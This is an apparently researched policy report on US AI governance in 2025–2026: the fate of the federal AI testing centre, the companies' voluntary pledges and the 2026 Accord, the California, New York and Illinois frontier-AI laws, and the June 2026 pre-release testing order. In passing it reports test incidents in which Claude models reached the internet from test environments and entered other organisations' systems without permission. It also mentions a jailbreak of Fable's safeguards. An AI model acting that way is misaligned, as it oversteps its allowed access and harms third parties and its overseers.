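The institute may have survived because influential people needed it. The administration could have closed it when it revoked Biden's order, when it cut staff or when it reorganised the office in June 2025, but kept it open each time. Five competing companies agreed to let the government test their models. OpenAI called for a stronger centre days before the pause on publication, and members of Congress from both parties have since defended its work.

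This shows that the institute had support, but it is less clear that the support saved it. Lutnick may have just liked NIST's work, and closing such a small office would have saved almost no money. Companies also have a self-interested reason to welcome a tester that cannot block a release and is officially industry's main contact in government.

The security agencies' interest was of limited help to the centre. In his June order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified cyber tests. Some officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the centre was already doing this work. The government wanted to be able to test models, but it was willing to build some of that capacity outside the centre.

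The more pessimistic view is that the office has survived but lost much of what made it useful. A test helps only if the developer, the government or the public acts on the result.

The evidence on how useful the centre is to developers is mixed. Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. The centre may have given its findings to the companies privately, so this is only suggestive. Its staff still include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

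The centre's influence inside government looked weak in the first half of 2026. When officials restricted Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline. Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. The best argument for moving senior staff to the White House is that it could increase that influence. The public no longer gets the centre's evaluation results.

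The institute has partly survived by the standard of "working as intended". The experts surveyed in 2023 wanted someone other than the developer to test powerful models before release, and the centre still does this, with more companies than before. But at least for now, it no longer provides public evidence that might embarrass a company or a president, which some people may also have wanted.

The 2024 election led to a new name and a narrower mission for the US AI Safety Institute. The renamed centre lost its publications and much of its independence later, under the same president, as officials became more worried about dangerous models. Greater concern about AI brought it more agreements but also more supervision. A planner who counts only elections would miss these later changes.

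Congress could make the centre more secure. In late June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's role into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A larger draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its provision on preemption, under which federal law displaces state law, had lost it most Democrats' support. Transformer argues that a statute would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, which is probably true. A law would also need to specify who appoints the director and what the centre must publish, because nobody had to abolish the centre to leave its top job empty or stop its reports.

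## What became of the companies' voluntary commitments?

The companies' safety pledges had no legal force, so Trump did not cancel them when he revoked Order 14110, and by their own terms they are still in effect. By the time Biden left office, however, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. In September 2026, six companies signed a new set of promises with Trump that covers fewer subjects.

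### Eight promises and no enforcement

Seven companies made the first pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts attack major new models to find flaws. The testers would check whether a model could hack, help with weapons, copy itself, or cause social harms such as discrimination. The companies would also guard the weights of unreleased models, give access only to employees who needed it, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. They would join a forum to share safety practices and information about new dangers, and develop watermarks or similar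 markers so that people could recognise AI-generated sound and images.

The other four promises were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, publish a safety report with each major model, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a company a few months behind the leaders could have released model after model without having promised to test any of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the threshold in September to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

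Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Biden's officials described the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, acknowledged that there was no set response if a company fell short, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. He still promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government."

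Companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including some from outside the United States, such as Samsung and the French developer Mistral AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. This went further than the 2023 text, which described no situation in which a company would stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, and again nobody could enforce them.

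### How many promises could outsiders confirm?

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, all taken word for word from the text. They then looked for documents in which each of the 16 companies itself showed that it had done what each indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The evidence stops at 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office.

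The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3% (4 of 30). The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

Scores varied even more between promises. Watermarking reached 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Protection of model weights came last at 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this promise, which is too high to be consistent with its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk named in the pledge, and only they had shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

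A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the safety reports, the companies had not agreed to publish any evidence, and they have a good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. Other scores may be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta's work with two child safety organisations, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

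It is also unclear how much the pledges changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but any company would want to advertise that even without a pledge.

### What happened under Trump

The later evidence is more scattered, and it differs from promise to promise.

Information sharing with the government increased. Wang and colleagues gave companies the point for information sharing if they let the AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. By that standard, the agreements Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed in May 2026 would raise the count from two of the sixteen companies to four. OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to publish some findings from the British institute's tests.

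The record on safety itself is worse. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. These disclosures were in the spirit of the companies' 2023 promise to share information about dangerous capabilities. The incidents probably broke no promise, because the companies had agreed in 2023 to test models for hacking ability but had not agreed to prevent every misuse of that ability by a model.

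Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a *New York Times* story that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the story is right, it suggests a problem with the promise to empower trust and safety teams. OpenAI had already scored zero on the indicator for that promise in 2024.

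The safety frameworks from Seoul are harder to judge. A company can leave its framework on its website while changing the thresholds in it, so counting published frameworks could overstate how many promises companies kept. Some states now also require large developers to publish frameworks, so a company may be keeping one only because the law requires it.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration was under pressure after the hacking incidents, and midterm elections were five weeks away. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,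 back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and one of the signatories, seems to have written most of the text. According to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he came up with the idea and circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the wording.

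Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure it does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
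4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duty. The table compares its promises with those of 2023. The 2026 column follows the near-complete text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

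| Promise | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Internal and external red-teaming for weapons, hacking, self-copying and social harms | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| **Preventing unintended hacking** | Testing only | Companies should ensure that models do not do it |
| **Outside checks** | Independent experts test models; rewards for people who report flaws | Independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
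| **Internal oversight** | Empowered trust and safety teams | Internal checking team and a board committee |
| **Information sharing** | Among companies and with governments | Regular meetings of companies to set standards |
| **Security of model weights** | Restricted access and insider threat programme | None |
| **Watermarking** | Markers for AI-generated sound and images | None |
| **Public reporting** | Safety report for each major new model | None; auditors report to the board committee |
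| **Risks to society** | Research on bias, privacy and harm to children | None |
| **Public benefit** | AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | None |
| **Future law** | Promises last until regulation replaces them | Companies accept that codifying the steps may make sense |

The companies promised more in 2026 than in 2023 about how they would supervise themselves. The commitments to an external auditor and a board committee are stronger than the vague 2023 promise to empower safety teams, and the commitment on hacking addresses a problem that had occurred. If companies carry out all four layers, their models could well be safer than under the 2023 pledges.

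The public would find out less about it, though. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments allow public verification, but the auditors under the Accord report to the company's board. They are also supposed to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and because the company decides what is intended, they could approve weak controls that work as designed.

Watermarking and research on bias were priorities of the Biden years, so their absence from the Accord is not very surprising. The omission of model-weight security is harder to explain, since the Trump administration might have been expected to care about it. None of the signatories withdrew their older promises when they signed the Accord, so Google is still formally committed to watermarking and to publishing safety reports. The executive order of June 2026 now covers government access to new models separately,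 as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes.

Only five of the sixteen earlier signatories signed the Accord, along with xAI, which was new. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had scored well above average on the 2023 pledges, Microsoft with 73.3% and Amazon with 66.7%, so carelessness about commitments doesn't seem enough to explain why they didn't sign.

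Opinions of the Accord mostly depend on whether people think self-regulation can work at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but argues that companies will not slow down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead benefits them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He thinks the Accord could lead to an industry standard, but that important questions remain unanswered.

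### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and on 3 December its members met the six companies to set dates. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where the September reports had named xAI.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

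These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. By February, journalists should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could hire an auditor on time and then give it very little to do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Do pledges outlast governments?

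The 2023 pledges formally outlasted the government that had secured them. Trump could end compute reporting with a signature, but he could not revoke a promise that Google had made. Wang and colleagues confirm that the pledges still stood after he rescinded Biden's order. To withdraw its promises, a company would have had to say so in public, which was harder than saying nothing.

Parts of the pledges, however, depended on the government. All sixteen companies earned credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium connected to the AI Safety Institute. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the same institute. If Lutnick had closed it in 2025, the companies could have been left without a partner to share information with, even if they were still willing.

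A new government can also change what companies promise without cancelling their earlier commitments. Trump's officials helped produce a second text, and the task force now asks about that one. The White House is unlikely to object if a company neglects its watermarks.

### Do pledges decay when no government asks about them?

Companies can stop keeping a pledge only if they kept it to begin with. Outsiders could confirm only about half of the promises made by the first fifteen signatories, although those companies had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and the government that had asked for the pledges was in office the whole time. Biden's officials had never set up a way to monitor the promises, so the election did not end a period of close attention in 2024.

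Specific requests from officials seem to help. The Accord had no dates for nine weeks and gained them after the task force met the companies. Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave the government access to their models under agreements with a particular office, not under their 2023 promise to engage closely with governments. It is hard to say how much the officials' requests contributed, because the public was also worried about AI in 2026 and the companies had reason to look responsible.

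A company's own interests probably matter as well. They would explain why every company described its model's capabilities, but not why half of the sixteen scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, since companies benefit from those reports.

A better test would be to score the same sixteen companies on the same 30 indicators using documents from 2026. Wang and colleagues have released their scores, sources and search scripts, so this should take fairly little work. If scores had fallen mainly on subjects the administration had dropped, such as watermarking and bias, and held steady on cyber and biological testing, that would be good evidence that pledges weaken without government attention. If they had fallen on all subjects, competition between the companies would be a more likely explanation.

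## Did state laws keep what Washington dropped?

The states kept part of what Washington dropped, mainly the companies' pledges. A company faces no penalty for breaking a promise to the White House, but since January 2026 a large developer has risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California for breaking its own published safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and all three states use the training threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order to decide which developers to cover. However, no state has set up an institute to test models or required companies to report planned training runs.

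### From a veto to three laws

California's legislature tried first, passing Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of the later law. Among other things, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

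The experts' final report, in June 2025, put most weight on transparency and reporting. The sponsor of SB 1047 then rewrote another bill, SB 53, around their findings (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). An earlier draft of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030 (drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators dropped that requirement before passage. The final bill still selected models by their size. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

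New York also weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before finalizing it. Legislators had passed the bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with them, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The bill had also lost a requirement for outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

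Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to a blog post by the software vendor Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as the main step beyond the other two states' laws.

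The table below is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is a late draft, but on the points in the table it matches Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three enacted laws.

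| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| **Extra duties for large developers** | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **Published safety framework** | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
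| **Independent audit** | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| **Registration of large developers** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as shown |

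The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that barely counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry most of these companies more than the fine.

### What the states kept

Legislators in California and New York set out to make a voluntary practice compulsory. In their laws' opening findings, they acknowledge that the main developers already publish safety frameworks, but object that not all of them provide enough consistent information. A large developer must now follow the framework it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. The company still chooses its own risk thresholds, though, so it could legally lower its standards as long as it disclosed the change.

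The states kept the compute threshold but dropped most of the reporting duty attached to it. Companies must publish a report when they release a model, but they no longer have to tell a government about planned training runs or large clusters. The registers in New York and Illinois will list a company's names, owners and contacts, but not its training plans. The nearest substitute for advance reporting is a confidential summary, normally submitted every three months, of any catastrophic risks a large developer has found in its internal use of its own models. The summary could warn officials about a dangerous model before release, if the developer has looked for the danger and described it fairly.

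California has at least planned for the threshold to go out of date. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, although legislators would have to make any change themselves.

Incident reporting is new, but all three laws define an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The test incidents of 2026, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, would probably not have qualified unless a model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

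No state took over AISI's work. Companies only have to describe how they use outside experts to assess their models. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. They can see unredacted documents but don't have to test the model. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas auditors under the 2026 Accord report to the company's board. If the Illinois audits go ahead in 2028, they will provide some of the public evidence that the federal centre has stopped publishing.

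The states were also slow to replace the federal rules. California's law came into force more than eleven months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Washington's attempts to stop them

Congress nearly blocked these state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 came after the moratorium failed. Newsom could hardly have signed a meaningful law if it had passed.

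Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the dispute from his Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, making it the first major state AI law to pass despite the order, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

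An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the order.

The test case was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending, so it had little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. Before any court ruled, Colorado's legislature rewrote the law, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a version based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version had lost many safety and testing requirements. The litigation may have hurried the legislators, which suggests that a legal challenge can matter without a judgment. But the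 legislators had already amended the law once, so it is hard to know how much difference the federal government made.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. By late November neither this theory nor the task force appears to have led to a court ruling.

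Congress could settle the matter, and several members tried in 2026. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe its combination of audits for leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

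The sponsors then took the part on frontier models out of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set national standards that vary with the size of the developer. It would also stop states from adding new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

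The bill's effect on the states could now change a good deal. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal rules would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, though Trump can veto what they pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. A floor would lead to disputes over which law is more protective, for example when a state has a shorter deadline for incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

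For now, in December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three laws.

### Is federalism insurance against turnover?

One argument for treating state laws as insurance is that California, New York and Illinois elect their governors halfway through a presidential term, so a new president doesn't arrive together with new state governments. But all three states vote on the same day, and Democratic governors signed all three laws, so one bad election for Democrats could endanger all of them. Illinois's law, SB 315, looks the safest, since nobody in the state House voted against it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains the law without attacking it. California's law faces a modest test in January 2027, when a new governor takes office because term limits kept Newsom from running again.

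A few large states can also reach every large developer. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company could avoid the law only by giving up the New York market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) both conclude that the three states have set a de facto national standard. Both law firms sell compliance advice, but a developer seems to have little reason to run a separate safety programme for each state. New York did, however, weaken its own law to achieve this consistency.

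If a future president drops a federal rule that developers were following in place of a state one, the state requirement can apply again. All three state laws let a developer meet the state's incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. California and New York must withdraw their approval if the federal rule stops being equivalent, and the state duty then applies again without a new vote. Illinois extends the arrangement to its whole law, but only if the federal rule includes comparable audits. No federal rule of this kind exists yet, and the state duties would resume only if Congress had not preempted them.

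Preemption is the main weakness of relying on state laws as a backup, because a government that ends a federal policy may also attack the state laws that replace it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a federal rule has a 70% chance of surviving the next presidential term and a similar state law has an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 94%. If a president who ends the federal rule also cuts the state law's chance to 50%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. The state law still helps, but a planner who assumed independence would overestimate how much.

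SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. An administration could therefore, in principle, use a contract to release a company from part of the law without asking Congress or a court.

States are also poorly placed to replace the security work. The administration's new cyber tests are classified, and companies will send their reports to emergency agencies in California and Illinois and a financial regulator in New York. These offices could hire technical staff, and New York's can charge large developers for its costs. But they would probably struggle to get intelligence about foreign hackers or to see the results of the federal tests.

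State politics has its own reversals. SB 1047 failed and the RAISE Act shrank without any turnover, under governors of the same party as the legislators who had passed them. The rules that survived were limited to what a governor with ties to the industry's home state, or a deal in Albany, would allow. A planner who wants mandatory outside testing can't assume that a friendly state will require it.

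There is very little evidence yet on how well these laws work. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first yearly report on safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will be anonymised, and if it lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether there were no serious incidents or companies failed to report them.

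## Why did the Trump administration return to pre-release testing in 2026?

The Trump administration returned to pre-release testing mainly because Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking. Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed his own on 2 June 2026, inviting companies to show the government their most capable models early. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models so severely that the company took them offline.

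### From Mythos to a cancelled ceremony

Until late March 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He thought federal regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that Sacks stepped down, but a Verge article quoted in The Week's *AI* describes him as pushed out. He continued to advise the administration afterward.

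Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it only to a small group of companies because it feared that hackers would use the model against critical infrastructure. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026). *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, so it was informally controlling the model before it had any written policy.

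By early May officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the government's review of new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Departments also argued over who should do the testing. Commerce wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too.

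They settled on a draft order for voluntary review up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks had called Trump that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump told journalists that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

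Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the order. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing in practice, and that a future administration might easily make it mandatory. Planners usually have the opposite worry, that the next government will end a policy.

### What changed in twelve days

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off a decision forever. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that night. Aides finished the text the next morning, and Trump signed it in private.

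The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some industry officials had pushed for 14), and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult.

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter review period and pushed for a clause against licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But he can't have won that clause after 21 May, because Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it from a leaked copy of the May draft. His call to Trump seems to have gained the industry twelve days and a shorter review. Sacks may have won a battle and "lost the war", according to Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance.

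### How the June order works

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the scheme:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". He consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon. NIST helps with the wider scheme but is not on the list for this decision.
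3. **Access.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period runs until a model is released to the trusted partners, although many press reports described it as running until public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model then stays with those partners, and it sets no deadline for the NSA to tell a developer whether its model is covered. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month.

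The order's licensing clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore can't draw licensing power from the order, but they can still use any power they have under other laws.

The table compares the order with the reporting scheme in Biden's.

| | October 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training compute, at a published threshold | Cyber capability, at a classified threshold |
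| **Legal force** | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| **What the government gets** | Reports on plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| **When** | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| **Risks covered** | Several, including biological weapons and hacking | Hacking |
| **Main agencies** | Commerce | NSA, Treasury and CISA |
| **Openness** | Draft rule open to public comment, company answers confidential | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |

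Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is only partly right. The new scheme goes further than the old one in one respect, because officials can learn more from testing a model than from reading a company's description of it. But a test of hacking ability is of little use to a planner worried about engineered diseases or loss of control.

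The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public had no chance to comment on those criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

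### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking, for general use (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

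The letter gave no details of the danger. Amazon's security team had reportedly told the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check either side's account.

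Commerce fairly often sends private letters like this to stop particular sales of chip technology to China, but a restriction on foreigners everywhere was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 export law and treated online use of a model as an export. The department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

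On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively (DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that access returned the next day. Fable 5 had been off the market for nearly three weeks.

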